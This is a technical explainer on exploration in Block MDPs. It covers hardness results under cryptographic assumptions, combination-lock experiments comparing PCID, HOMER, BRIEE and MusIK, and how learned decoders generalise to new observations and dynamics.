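Golowich and colleagues prove a stronger result for algorithms that call a regression oracle. If strong enough encryption exists, then in some Block MDPs any such algorithm needs either exponential time or an exponentially accurate oracle, even when the goal is only to maximize a given reward.

The reason is that the agent has no useful regression problem to give the oracle. Regression needs a label, and the natural label is the action the agent took. This works with a fixed start, as on the original machine, where whether the agent pressed "flip" or "stay" at the first step predicts the second display. With the random start, the state is L or R with equal probability after any fixed sequence of buttons, so the buttons don't help predict any single display. They do carry information about two displays together, because "flip" means that the states differ.

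HOMER's classifier and MusIK's predictor both rely on regression in which the label depends on the latent states behind two observations rather than one. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* proves that an algorithm that can do this two-observation regression can explore any Block MDP in polynomial time, using a simplified HOMER that no longer needs reachability. Conversely, an algorithm that can explore can also do two-observation regression, provided the environment may include two extra latent states that the agent can always recognize. Under that mild condition, no weaker oracle is enough for an agent that plays every episode from the start.

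The proof of the converse uses a game like the guessing game above. The agent sees x₁, names a number a, and then sees x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)² and a blank state otherwise. The policy that most often reaches a given latent state must name the right probability for pairs whose x₂ comes from that state. The exploration algorithm returns one such policy for each latent state, and one-observation regression then learns from x₂ which policy's number to use.

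The result shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the algorithm is not practical. One formula in its pseudocode raises a tolerance parameter to the 64th power. In the example with three latent states and 100 steps, that factor is about 10⁻²²³.

One-observation regression is enough in single-step problems, where there is nothing to explore, and in deterministic environments, where fixed action sequences reach every state. It is also enough when the agent already has data that covers the environment, or when it can return to any observation it has seen. In the last case, the agent can return to one stored observation many times, try each action, and label the results by where they came from. Because the starting observation is fixed, the label depends on only one new observation. This result was the first proof that such returns reduce computation.

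The theory fails for environments only slightly more general than Block MDPs. In one such class, the probability of the next observation still depends on the current latent state and the action, but the next observation's latent state is no longer enough to infer how the agent probably reached it. These environments are still low-rank MDPs. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* studies them with decoders that compare a weighted sum of the observation's coordinates with a threshold. Regression provably runs in polynomial time for these decoders, but exploration is intractable under an assumption from lattice cryptography, even if the agent can return to earlier observations. The difficulty is only computational, since a polynomial amount of data would still be enough.

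### Do the hardness assumptions survive 2026?

These results depend on three unproved assumptions. The separation between exploration and regression requires LPN with k secret bits to be hard when δ = 2^(−k/log log k). This means that no algorithm finds the secret in time 2^(ck/log log k), for any constant c, even with a short hint that depends only on k. An algorithm could read enough data to determine the secret in roughly that time, but the best known algorithm is slower, at 2^(O(k/log log log k)).

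The result on regression oracles assumes that pseudorandom permutations with sub-exponential security exist. These are scrambling functions that no algorithm running in time 2^(ℓ^c) can tell from random ones, where ℓ is the length of the key and c is a positive constant.

The result beyond Block MDPs assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. In this problem, an algorithm receives random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1. It must decide whether the numbers are arbitrary or were produced by applying a hidden linear function to the vectors, adding a little noise, and removing the whole-number part of the result.

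In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other hardness results assume. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be satisfied, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm, and OpenAI announced another.

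None of the three assumptions follows from the hypothesis, and the new algorithms do not seem to threaten them. Writing the LPN problem as a 3-SAT formula takes at least one variable per sample, and the noise is so heavy that the number of samples is nearly exponential in k. Solving a formula of that size takes far longer than trying all 2^k secrets. The assumption about permutations survives because it allows c to be very small, whereas the refutation only shows that the exponent for 3-SAT grows more slowly than n. In practice the refutation changes even less, since Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

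Work on learning parity with noise (LPN) mostly supports the computational hardness result for block MDPs. Golowich and colleagues had to show that LPN stays hard when the noise in a small batch of samples is slightly correlated, as it is within an episode. A result announced by the International Association for Cryptologic Research in December 2025 (IACR (2025)) strengthens this step by raising the tolerable correlation for batches of k samples from the order of 2^(−k) to 2^(−k/2). It also gives an algorithm that breaks the batch version when some noise pattern is rare enough, so LPN does not stay hard under arbitrary correlation.

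*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes whether LPN's average-case hardness follows from its worst-case hardness as a central open question. The paper studies low noise, whereas the separation needs high noise. Quantum computers may threaten the lattice assumption. A draft from August 2026 describes a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, and researchers were still disputing it in October.

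## What do experiments with combination locks show?

Upper bounds predict poorly how an algorithm will do in a particular environment, so researchers also test their algorithms in experiments. For Block MDPs they mostly use combination locks, environments in which one wrong action at any step makes the final reward unreachable. Researchers know a lock's latent states, correct actions and best possible score because they built it, so they can diagnose failures more easily than in a video game.

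### How to build a lock

Du and colleagues built a lock with three latent states at each step, two good and one bad, and four actions. In a good state, two of the actions lead to a good state at the next step, and the other two lead to the bad state, from which the agent cannot return to a good state. At the last step, two of the four actions in each good state give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. No other action gives a reward, so the best possible average reward per episode is 0.5. The program that creates the lock assigns the good actions at random, separately for every state.

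Each of the two safe actions has a different good state as its target. The action always reaches its target in the deterministic version, but in the stochastic version it reaches the other good state with probability 0.1. Both versions satisfy PCID's separation assumption, with margins of 2 and 1.6 respectively.

An agent that acts at random stays on the good path with probability one half at each step, so it completes a 15-step lock about once in 33,000 episodes. No reward along the way shows whether it is getting closer.

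The agent sees observations rather than the state, and in the version called Lock-Bernoulli each observation is H + 3 bits. Three of the bits encode the state, with exactly one of them equal to 1, and the other H are coin flips, like the noise pixels on the two-button machine. A 50-step lock has about 3.4 quadrillion possible observations.

### Separating seeing from exploring

An agent can fail on such a lock because it cannot tell the states apart or because it explores badly. Du and colleagues separated these causes by showing the latent state to two tabular learners, while PCID had to work from the bits. One was ordinary Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, which gradually reduces its share of random actions from 100% to 1%. The other was Optimistic Q-learning, which has near-optimal guarantees for small, visible state spaces.

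Every run lasted 100,000 episodes, and a lock counted as solved once the agent's running average reward reached 0.25, half the best possible. Du and colleagues ran 25 random variations of each setting and plotted the median for each algorithm's best hyperparameters, which are chosen before training.

Q-learning solved short locks but none with 15 or more steps. Poor perception cannot explain this failure, because the algorithm was given the state directly. At 15 steps, about one random episode in 65,000 earns a reward, so 100,000 random episodes would yield only one or two rewards. In a longer run of a million episodes, Q-learning did solve the 15-step lock, after 170,000 episodes.

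For Optimistic Q-learning and PCID, the number of episodes needed grew almost in proportion to the length of the lock, and PCID needed about five times as many at every length. Both explore systematically, but only PCID has to learn a decoder, so the factor of five is roughly the effect of not seeing the state. The factor is small partly because this state is easy to decode, since three bits encode it and a linear function can read them.

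PCID's two main hyperparameters are the number of clusters and the number of episodes per step. On the stochastic 20-step lock, the best values were 3 clusters and 300 episodes, for a total of only about 6,000 episodes of exploration. PCID failed when either number was too small but still worked when they were too large, so a high guess is safer than a low one when the number of latent states is unknown.

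### When the blocks overlap

Du and colleagues also tested PCID on Lock-Gaussian, a lock that breaks the block assumption. The three coordinates for the state hold a 1 and two 0s, and every coordinate then receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Any state can therefore produce any observation, although some combinations are extremely unlikely.

The blocks overlap more as σ grows. The best decoder picks the largest of the three numbers. It makes almost no mistakes at σ = 0.1, about one in 2,500 observations at σ = 0.2, and about one in 60 at σ = 0.3.

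With linear decoders and little noise, PCID did about as well as before, but it got worse as the noise grew. At σ = 0.3, it could not solve the stochastic 40-step lock within 100,000 episodes. With small neural networks as decoders, it did well at σ = 0.1 and 0.2 but failed at 0.3 on both the deterministic and stochastic 30-step locks.

Du and colleagues expected the failure at 40 steps because they consider the block assumption severely violated at that noise level. The overlap alone doesn't seem enough to cause it, though. About half of all 40-step episodes contain at least one misreading, but a misreading leads to a wrong action only half the time, since two of the four actions are safe in any good state. An agent that knew the lock perfectly and used the best decoder would still average about 0.35, well above the pass mark of 0.25. Much of the failure must therefore arise during learning,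 where PCID uses the states it decoded at one step as labels for the next.

The deterministic lock supports the same conclusion. A fixed sequence of actions opens it, so an agent could succeed without using its observations. PCID has a simpler version for deterministic environments that searches for such sequences and should be much less sensitive to noise, but Du and colleagues tested the general version.

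Another measure was the first episode in which an agent earned any reward. PCID with neural networks almost always found the reward within 100,000 episodes, even where its average reward stayed low. In those cases, it either explored successfully but made poor use of what it found, or needed somewhat more time.

### Misleading rewards and a random start

Misra and colleagues designed a harder version, the "diabolical combination lock". It again has two good states and one bad state at each step, but it has ten actions, only one of which is correct in each good state. An episode begins in either good state with equal probability, and a correct action leads to either good state at the next step with equal probability.

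No fixed sequence of actions opens this lock reliably, because the agent cannot know in advance which good state it will be in. In a 100-step lock, the two good states have different correct actions at about 90 of the steps, so even the best fixed sequence succeeds about once in 10²⁷ episodes, compared with once in 10¹⁰⁰ for random play.

The early rewards also favor leaving the correct path. The last correct action gives a reward of 5, but each earlier move from one good state to another gives −1/(H − 1), so a perfect episode totals 4. In the three-step lock, the correct first action gives −0.5. Under random play, the agent then has a 0.1 probability of receiving another −0.5 and a 0.01 probability of receiving the 5, and these cancel on average. The correct first action is therefore worth −0.5 and any wrong one is worth 0, so an agent that relies on its early average returns learns to leave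 the path at the first step.

Each observation starts as a vector of zeros with two ones, which mark the state and the step number. The lock adds Gaussian noise and multiplies the result by a Hadamard matrix, a fixed table of 1s and −1s that spreads each entry over all coordinates. For a 100-step lock, the vector has 128 numbers, and no single one is enough to identify the state.

Misra and colleagues compared HOMER with PCID and three standard deep-learning agents. DQN estimates the values Q(s, a) with a neural network and explores with ε-greedy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a network to choose actions directly and explores by keeping some randomness in its choices. The third agent adds Random Network Distillation (RND) to PPO. RND trains one network to predict the outputs of another, fixed network, and gives a bonus for observations where the prediction is poor, since these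 are probably unfamiliar.

Each agent had up to 10 million episodes and five runs per setting. The table gives the median number of episodes before the mean return reached 2, half of the optimum. It omits PCID and PPO without the bonus because they failed at every length, including three steps.

| Steps in the lock | DQN | PPO with RND | HOMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,200 | 22,000 | 92,000 |
| 6 | failed | 39,000 | 190,000 |
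| 12 | failed | 890,000 | 370,000 |
| 25 | failed | 1.63 million | 800,000 |
| 50 | failed | failed | 1.64 million |
| 100 | failed | failed | 6.54 million |

PPO failed on a 3-step lock without the RND bonus but solved a 25-step lock with it. At 50 steps, one or two of the five runs with the bonus succeeded. At 100 steps, PPO with the bonus did not explore beyond about step 28.

HOMER is slower on short locks because it collects a large, fixed amount of data for every step, even the easy ones. But its runs are much more consistent. At 12 steps, its five runs took between 370,000 and 380,000 episodes, while runs of PPO with RND took between 200,000 and about 3 million.

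The figure of 6.54 million episodes overstates how long HOMER takes to learn the lock. It explores for about 1 million episodes, during which its return falls because it keeps incurring the small penalties, then takes another 2 million to find a policy for the real reward. From about 3 million episodes on, it plays perfectly. The mean return reaches 2 only at 6.54 million because it includes all the earlier episodes.

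HOMER needs a guess at N, the number of groups at each step. With N = 1 it inevitably failed, because every observation then falls into the same group. With N = 2, 3 and 4, it needed 6.54, 6.65 and 6.70 million episodes, so guessing too high added few episodes. Two groups are enough for exploration because the two good states are backward inseparable, meaning that every policy reaches them equally often. HOMER also learned a finer grouping that separates the good states from each other. Misra and colleagues used this grouping to estimate the transition probabilities for the first four steps, with errors of at most 0.03.

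### Why PCID failed at three steps

PCID solved locks with dozens of steps in the experiments of Du and colleagues, but it failed on a three-step lock in those of Misra and colleagues, who attribute the failure to PCID's separation assumption. In their lock, any action that leads to one good state leads to the other equally often, so the two states have identical backward vectors and PCID merges them. An agent that treats them as one state has to guess which state's correct action to take at every step. If the correct actions differ at all three steps, it averages a return of about 0.25, below the pass mark of 2.

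The random start alone would also have made PCID fail. PCID assumes a fixed start, so it takes the same first action in both starting states, and in nine locks out of ten that action is wrong half the time. Even if it then did everything else perfectly, it would average 2 from that point on, and its mean over the whole run, including exploration, would stay below the pass mark. The experiment shows that PCID cannot handle this lock, but not which of the two broken assumptions matters more in practice.

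### BRIEE, MusIK and borrowed numbers

Zhang and colleagues tested BRIEE on a lock with the same latent states but different rewards. Reaching a good state at the last step gives a reward of 1, and leaving the path gives 0.1 half the time. BRIEE, like HOMER, solved locks of all lengths up to 100 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LSVI-UCB, which explores systematically with bonuses but needs features as input. They gave it up to a thousand random nonlinear functions of the observation as features, and it solved locks of at most 12 steps. It failed on longer locks because these features did not reveal the state, whereas Q-learning was given the state but explored badly.

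They also compared BRIEE's decoder with the true states on a 25-step lock. It separated all three states at nearly every step, but it confused the two good states at two steps where they happened to have the same correct action. Both states therefore led to the same next states, so the agent gained nothing by telling them apart. With ten actions, one would expect the correct actions to match at two or three of the 25 steps.

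The dense-reward lock has 30 steps and gives a reward of 0.1 for every move to a good state, plus 1 at the end, for a total of 3.9. BRIEE reliably reached this total with orders of magnitude fewer episodes than PPO, even though the intermediate rewards might be expected to help PPO by guiding it. The experimenters had reduced BRIEE's exploration bonus to a tenth of its earlier value. This is sensible for a lock that needs less exploration, but it requires knowing that beforehand. HOMER cannot benefit from the dense rewards because it explores without using rewards.

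The low-rank variant, also with 30 steps, drops the block structure. The environment turns each observation into three probabilities, draws a latent state from them and applies the agent's action to that state, so the observation no longer determines the latent state. BRIEE matched LSVI-UCB, which was given the true features, while PPO with RND failed completely. Zhang and colleagues argue that HOMER provably fails on this lock.

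The departure from a Block MDP is small, however. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues list, the environment draws the state that produced the observation about 98% of the time. Over 30 steps, even a perfect agent leaves the path in roughly four episodes out of ten. Still, the result supports only the modest conclusion that BRIEE tolerates a little blurring between states, which its guarantee does not cover.

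Mhammedi and colleagues tested MusIK on the diabolical lock. At 100 steps, HOMER and BRIEE needed almost three times as many episodes as MusIK. The team tried budgets of 60,000 to 75,000 episodes for 25 steps, 250,000 to 450,000 for 50 steps and 1.0 to 1.3 million for 100 steps. These budgets grow roughly as the square of the length H. MusIK's theoretical bound grows as H¹⁷ on such locks, because it depends on the total number of latent states across all steps.

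The comparisons between the three algorithms are less reliable than the individual results. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun HOMER but reused the results of Misra and colleagues, whose lock gives different rewards. Mhammedi and colleagues took the numbers for both HOMER and BRIEE from Zhang and colleagues. The criteria for success also differ. Misra and colleagues required the mean return to reach half of the optimum, Zhang and colleagues required 20 test episodes to average the full reward after five policy updates in a row, and Mhammedi and colleagues required 50 test episodes to do so once. For HOMER at 100 steps, the choice of criterion alone can determine whether the result is 3 million or 6.5 million episodes. A threefold advantage is probably real, but smaller differences could come from the different rewards and criteria.

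An agent that can see the state and is designed for combination locks could try untested actions one at a time. It would find the correct one among ten after 4.5 wrong attempts on average, and there are two good states at each of 100 steps, so it would need about 900 failed episodes. MusIK needs over a thousand times as many. Part of the gap arises because MusIK is not designed specifically for locks, but hiding the state still seems to make a much larger difference here than the factor of five that Du and colleagues measured.

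### Locks in recent work

*Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (2024) uses the ten-action lock, with three hidden states per step, to test an agent that learns partly from previously recorded data.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use combination locks in which the agent observes the state directly. In the bidirectional version, the first action leads into one of two locks, one with a final reward of 0.25 and the other with a final reward of 1. An agent that opens the lock with the smaller reward first may settle for it. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically swaps the two rewards, so the agent has to notice the change and explore again. *DARLING* (2026) instead gradually changes where the first action leads, so that an action that initially leads to one lock 98% of the time eventually leads there only 2% of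 the time. In *ReversedQ* (2026), a method called RandomizedQ scored 9.5% on the bidirectional lock, with a margin of error of 11 points.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses a gentler lock with two actions, in which an agent that makes a mistake returns to the start and can try again. It compares an agent that sees the current state with one that knows only the starting state and its own earlier actions.

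The agent has nothing to decode in these four papers, so their experiments test exploration, adaptation or memory, but not the combination of exploration and decoding that makes Block MDPs hard. The same is true of the DeepSea grid in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*.

The older results suggest that better perception would not help agents explore. An image encoder pretrained on many pictures could make the latent state much easier to infer, and so reduce the disadvantage of not observing it directly. But Q-learning failed at 15 steps even when it could see the state. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, can be used to plan a route through states for which it has data, but on a 100-step lock, random play almost never provides data from past the first 20 or so steps.

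### How far can one trust a lock?

The lock experiments are small in several ways. There are only three latent states per step, and the emission map is a linear scrambling of a short code. HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK all used linear functions to decode it, followed by a choice of the largest output. Mhammedi and colleagues note that some matrix of this form gives the true decoder exactly, apart from the noise. For a 100-step lock, the matrix at each step has 3 × 128 = 384 entries. The learner thus starts with a decoder class that contains the right answer and little else, whereas with camera images nobody can be sure that the class contains the right answer at all. (Whether a decoder still works when the observations change is a separate question, which requires tests with new emission maps.)

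Mhammedi and colleagues point out that the lock is, strictly speaking, harder than a Block MDP, since Gaussian noise allows two states to produce the same observation. The noise makes almost no difference at a standard deviation of 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues list, because the best decoder then confuses two states only about once in a trillion observations. Misra and colleagues give 0.1 as the variance, but it is almost certainly the standard deviation there too. With a variance of 0.1, the best decoder would confuse the good states more than once in a hundred observations, and even a perfect agent would leave the path in about two out of three 100-step episodes, yet HOMER played perfectly and consistently. The only lock that really tests overlapping blocks is therefore the one by Du and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

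The algorithms in the experiments also differ from those in the theorems. HOMER's theory requires a full policy search for every target, but in the experiments it first tried to extend an old policy by one action and did the full search only if this failed. MusIK predicted only the most recent action, without the multi-step prediction that gives it its name. Both shortcuts work on a lock because the best way to reach a good state always passes through a good state one step earlier. They would fail in the garden example, where extending an old policy is not enough. So these results are not evidence that multi-step prediction helps, although Mhammedi and colleagues suggest that it may explain MusIK's advantage.

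The locks also don't test the main theoretical advance of BRIEE and MusIK, which is that they don't need the reachability assumption. For each state in the diabolical lock, some policy reaches it at least half the time. A lock with a state that no policy reaches often would test the difference, and HOMER's bound suggests that HOMER would do poorly there.

The reported numbers also leave out the episodes used for tuning. Misra and colleagues chose HOMER's data budgets by running six combinations of them on the lock, and an agent facing an unknown environment would have to count those episodes in its total. They also tuned the competing algorithms, trying up to fifteen combinations of settings for PPO with RND, so the comparison is not obviously unfair. Mhammedi and colleagues tuned MusIK on the 100-step lock with a random seed that they did not reuse in the evaluation.

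A more serious worry is that the designers of the algorithms also designed the tests. PCID did well on the lock by Du and colleagues, which satisfies its assumptions. Misra and colleagues then built a lock around two states that PCID cannot separate, and Zhang and colleagues added a variant that, they argue, HOMER cannot solve. Each new algorithm does better than its predecessor on a lock with a feature the predecessor cannot handle. These results could reflect steady progress, but they would look much the same if each algorithm had weaknesses that its designers had no reason to look for.

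The best defence of locks is that they are meant as controlled experiments, not as samples of realistic tasks. Misra and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept. When an agent fails on a video game, the cause could be perception, exploration, memory or too little training. On a lock, the experimenter can remove one difficulty at a time. Giving Q-learning the hidden state removes the perception problem, and adding RND to PPO changes only the exploration. The experimenter can also compare the learned decoder with the true states, which is impossible for most games.

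This defence works better for failures than for successes. An agent that cannot open a 6-step lock with three states per step has a weakness, regardless of who designed the lock, and there is no reason to expect that weakness to disappear on harder tasks with misleading rewards. Opening a 100-step lock shows only that an agent can combine decoding and exploration when decoding is easy.

The defence also depends on changing only one thing at a time, but the diabolical lock differs from the lock by Du and colleagues in having a random start, merged backward vectors, more actions and misleading rewards. Running PCID on the diabolical lock with a fixed start, and on the older lock with a random one, would have separated the two explanations for PCID's failure, and PCID takes only minutes on a laptop.

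## Does what the agent learned carry over to new observations and new tasks?

In the lock experiments, each agent faced the same emission map in every episode. Outside the laboratory, people repaint walls, replace cameras and load robots with heavier tools. "Generalisation" covers all of these changes, but the block assumption helps with some far more than with others.

An agent may see new observations from the same emission map, as it does at nearly every press of the two-button machine. The block assumption helps here because the true decoder also covers observations the agent has never seen. If the decoder class contains the true decoder, a few thousand labelled displays are enough to find a decoder that is right on almost all new ones. But that accuracy is an average over the states the agent visited. If the agent spent 99.9% of its time in L, a decoder could misread every display from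 R and still be right 99.9% of the time.

The emission map may change while the latent states, transitions and rewards stay the same, as when the machine gets a new screen. The block assumption doesn't guarantee that the old decoder will still work, because it only rules out latent states sharing observations within one environment. If the new screen shows L with a lit pixel and R with a dark one, the assumption still holds, but the old decoder would be wrong every time.

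Finally, the rewards or the dynamics may change. If only the rewards change, and they depend on the latent state and action, the agent can reuse its policy cover instead of exploring again. If the dynamics change, the old policy may perform badly even if the decoder is perfect.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that improving generalisation is an underspecified goal without further assumptions, because a method that helps with one kind of change can hurt with another.

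### When the background gives the state away

A new emission map has a simple effect on a policy that looks only at the current observation. In latent state s, such a policy π takes action a with probability

π_q(a | s) = Σ π(a | x) · q(x | s), summed over all x.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) proves that running a policy π on the observations gives the same distribution of states, actions and rewards as running a corresponding policy π_q on the latent states. Changing the emission map is therefore equivalent to changing the agent's policy while the latent environment stays the same.

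Suppose the machine shows its state as a handwritten letter, L or R, on a red or green background, and draws a new display at every step. The handwriting is messy, so the best letter-reading rule in the decoder class is right 75% of the time. The background colour is also a hint, with green suggesting R and red suggesting L. This hint is right 90% of the time in training room A, 80% in training room B and only 10% in the test room. Assume L and R are equally common in the data, errors in the letter reading and the colour hint are independent, and the training data include the true state.

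An ordinary learner pools the two training rooms and picks the rule that is right most often. Colour is right 85% of the time and the other cue 75%, so it picks colour. Combining the cues doesn't help, because the combined rule follows colour whenever they disagree. The agent presses "flip" when it reads the state as L and "stay" when it reads it as R. In the test room it therefore flips with probability 0.1 in L and 0.9 in R, and in the long run it spends one press in ten in the rewarding state R, compared with five in ten if it pressed at random.

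An invariant learner compares the rooms. The colour rule is right 90% of the time in one room and 80% in the other, while the letter rule is right 75% of the time in both. Because the relation between colour and state differs between rooms, the learner uses the letter. It fits the training data less well, but spends 75% of its presses in R in every room.

If the decoder class could read the letters perfectly, the ordinary learner would also choose the letter, given enough data, because the colour is sometimes wrong. Invariance helps when the reliable cue is harder to read than the shortcut. It also needs training rooms where the colour's accuracy differs. If the colour were right 90% of the time in both rooms, it would look as stable as the letter.

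*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a test on coloured handwritten digits that uses the same three percentages. An ordinary classifier was right on 27% of the test digits. Invariant risk minimisation, a popular way to train networks on this principle, did worse because it enforced an invariance that does not hold when the label determines the colour. A new method that infers the right invariance from the data reached 45%, still below the 50% that guessing would give.

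Robots can also learn to rely on irrelevant background features. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot was trained on demonstrations of two strategies for taking a book from a shelf, each more common with one background colour. On a white background, it often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

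### Testing for invariance

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, study families of Block MDPs that share latent states, transitions and rewards but have different emission maps. If two environments can produce the same observation, it must come from the same latent state in both, so one decoder is correct for the whole family. Any policy that uses this decoder and is optimal in training is also optimal in every other environment, a result that *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls trivial. The hard part is finding the decoder from a few training environments.

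The simplest version of the method assumes that an observation is a list of variables, some of which make up the state. It relies on invariant causal prediction, a statistical test that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016. The learner predicts a target, such as the reward, from a set of variables and checks whether the same prediction rule works equally well in every training environment. It rejects sets that fail and keeps the variables that appear in every remaining set.

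The algorithm has to repeat the test because future rewards matter too. In CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the current reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but later rewards also depend on their velocities. The algorithm therefore makes each variable it finds a new target and continues until it finds no new ones. The number of sets to test for each target grows exponentially with the number of variables, reaching about two million with 21 pixels.

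Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that the variables that affect the reward, directly or through later steps, form a bisimulation in every environment of the family, including those the agent has never seen. Besides the block assumption, their Theorem 1 has three conditions:

- The current variables affect only the current reward and the next step's variables.
- Given the current observation, the next step's variables are independent of one another.
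- Each environment results from an intervention on a single variable, and that variable must not be one that affects the reward.

This shows that the right variables transfer, but not that the learner will find them. To show that it will, the researchers assume that transitions and rewards are linear and that the training environments vary enough. Their counterexample is a variable that never changes in training. Adding it to the state does no harm there, so no test on the training environments can reject it, but the grouping fails when a new environment changes the variable. For example, if every training room had a red background, the rule "R if the letter looks like R and the background is red" would work as well as reading the letter alone, but it would fail in a green room.

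### From variables to images

No single camera pixel gives the robot's position, so the variable-selection method does not suit images. For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues train neural networks. One encoder, shared by all environments, produces a code meant to hold the latent state, and a separate encoder for each environment produces a code for everything else. Other networks predict the next codes, reconstruct the next image from both, and predict the reward from the shared code alone. A classifier is trained to identify an image's environment from the shared code, while the shared encoder is trained to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. If the walls are blue in one environment and yellow in another, the shared code has to leave out the wall colour.

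This check differs from the invariance test and would miss the problem in the letter example. Half the displays in each room are green, so the colour does not help identify the room, and the reward predictor relies on the colour because the colour is right more often. The classifier can even do harm if the agent visits R more often in one room than in the other, because the state then helps identify the room and training pushes the encoder to hide it.

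The method's guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted value in terms of the largest errors in predicting rewards and next codes over all observations in the family. Data from the training environments cannot limit those errors on images that appear only in a new environment.

The researchers ran four kinds of experiment:

| Task | Training environments | Held-out environments | Compared with | Result |
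|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next values of three variables | 3 noise settings | Irrelevant variable set to new values | Linear regression on all variables | Zero error; regression errors grew without limit |
| Predict what a simulated running robot does next, from images | 2 background colours | 2 new colours | One training environment; one model for pooled data; invariant risk minimisation | Lowest error |
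| Imitate an expert from images | 2 camera angles | 1 new angle | Single-task and multi-task learning | Error grew, but more slowly |
| Swing up and balance a pole | Extra variable equal to 1 or 2 times a state variable | 3 times the state variable | Ordinary agent on pooled data; invariant risk minimisation | Much smaller loss of reward |

The image and pole results are averages over ten runs. In the pole task, the researchers added noise to the real state variable so that the misleading copy was the cleaner signal, like the colour in the letter example. The ordinary agent failed even without the noise. The results are encouraging for only two training environments, but the new background colours came from the same range as the training ones, and nobody had to discover which aspects of the image might change.

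### Tests that change only the picture

More recent benchmarks systematically vary how the observations look while keeping the underlying task fixed, as *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did earlier. Cherepanov and colleagues built a simple platform game where the agent must run right and jump over obstacles, and trained a standard PPO agent on one visual appearance of the game. The table gives the average success rates over 34 pairs of training and test appearances.

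| What changes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the ground and obstacles | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting figures | 81% | 56% |
| The agent's own appearance | 76% | 60% |

These figures overstate the agent's performance, because each is the best result at any point in training, and the researchers picked the best point for the changed appearance by testing on that appearance. Even so, after a change of background the agent succeeded less often on average than a policy that ignores its observations and always runs right and jumps. That policy succeeds 59% of the time, though its score is terrible because jumping reduces the reward.

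Training on varied backgrounds also helped a lot. An agent trained on black backgrounds lost 99% of its success rate on purple, lime and indigo ones. An agent trained on red, green and blue lost only 19% on the same three new colours, and one trained on three photographs lost nothing on a fourth. None of these agents used an invariance test, so a network that can identify the state well enough may need only a few different backgrounds to learn to ignore them. Randomly recolouring patches of the training images helped on seven of the eight hardest changes, but large gaps in performance remained.

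In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on one appearance and found the directions in which its codes varied most. New backgrounds, distractors and agent textures mostly shifted and stretched the codes along those same directions, and ten directions accounted for nearly all of the change. So they added random noise along these directions during training to teach the policy to tolerate such shifts. On a standard set of video games, adding this noise beat training on altered images in four games out of five. But a policy that tolerates small shifts will still take the wrong action if a new emission map moves the code for L to where the code for R used to be, as reversing the colours would.

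An agent can also avoid the problem by ignoring the picture. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only inputs are past rewards and actions. These policies receive no colour information, and changing the colours barely affected their average score (from 97.1 to 96.0 on the simplest task). They reached between 66% and 95% of the performance of agents that are given the state. This approach would work perfectly on the two-button machine, because the last reward and the last button together reveal the current state. It would be useless on a combination lock, because no reward arrives until the end.

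### When the dynamics change

A heavier pole or a slippery floor changes the transitions. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) describes families of environments that differ in this way with a hidden parameter θ. All environments in a family share their latent states, actions, rewards and emission map, but the transition probabilities depend on θ, which stays fixed during an episode. For a family of worn machines, θ could be the probability that a button works. The agent never sees θ, but it gets a label for each environment, such as "machine 3".

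The method learns one encoder for observations, a code for each environment label, and a single transition model that takes the code as an input. Training makes the distance between two codes match the average Wasserstein distance between the model's predicted next states in the two environments. Machines whose buttons work 90% and 88% of the time get similar codes, while a machine whose buttons work 10% of the time gets a distant one.

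Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues also bound the loss when an agent applies what it learned in environment i to environment j:

ε_R + γ(ε_T + ε_θ + |θᵢ − θⱼ|) · R_max / (2(1 − γ)).

Here ε_R and ε_T measure how much the rewards and transitions of merged observations differ, ε_θ is the error in the estimated parameter, R_max is the largest reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later. The formula appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because errors recur at every step. Suppose the encoder merges two states, each of which the agent can never leave. Button 1 gives a reward of 0.01 in the first state, and button 2 gives a reward of 0.01 in the second. Then ε_R is 0.01 and the other error terms are zero. An agent that always presses button 1 loses 0.01 at every step in the second state, which adds up to a discounted loss of 1 when γ is 0.99. With the factor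 included, the possible loss still grows with the difference between the environments.

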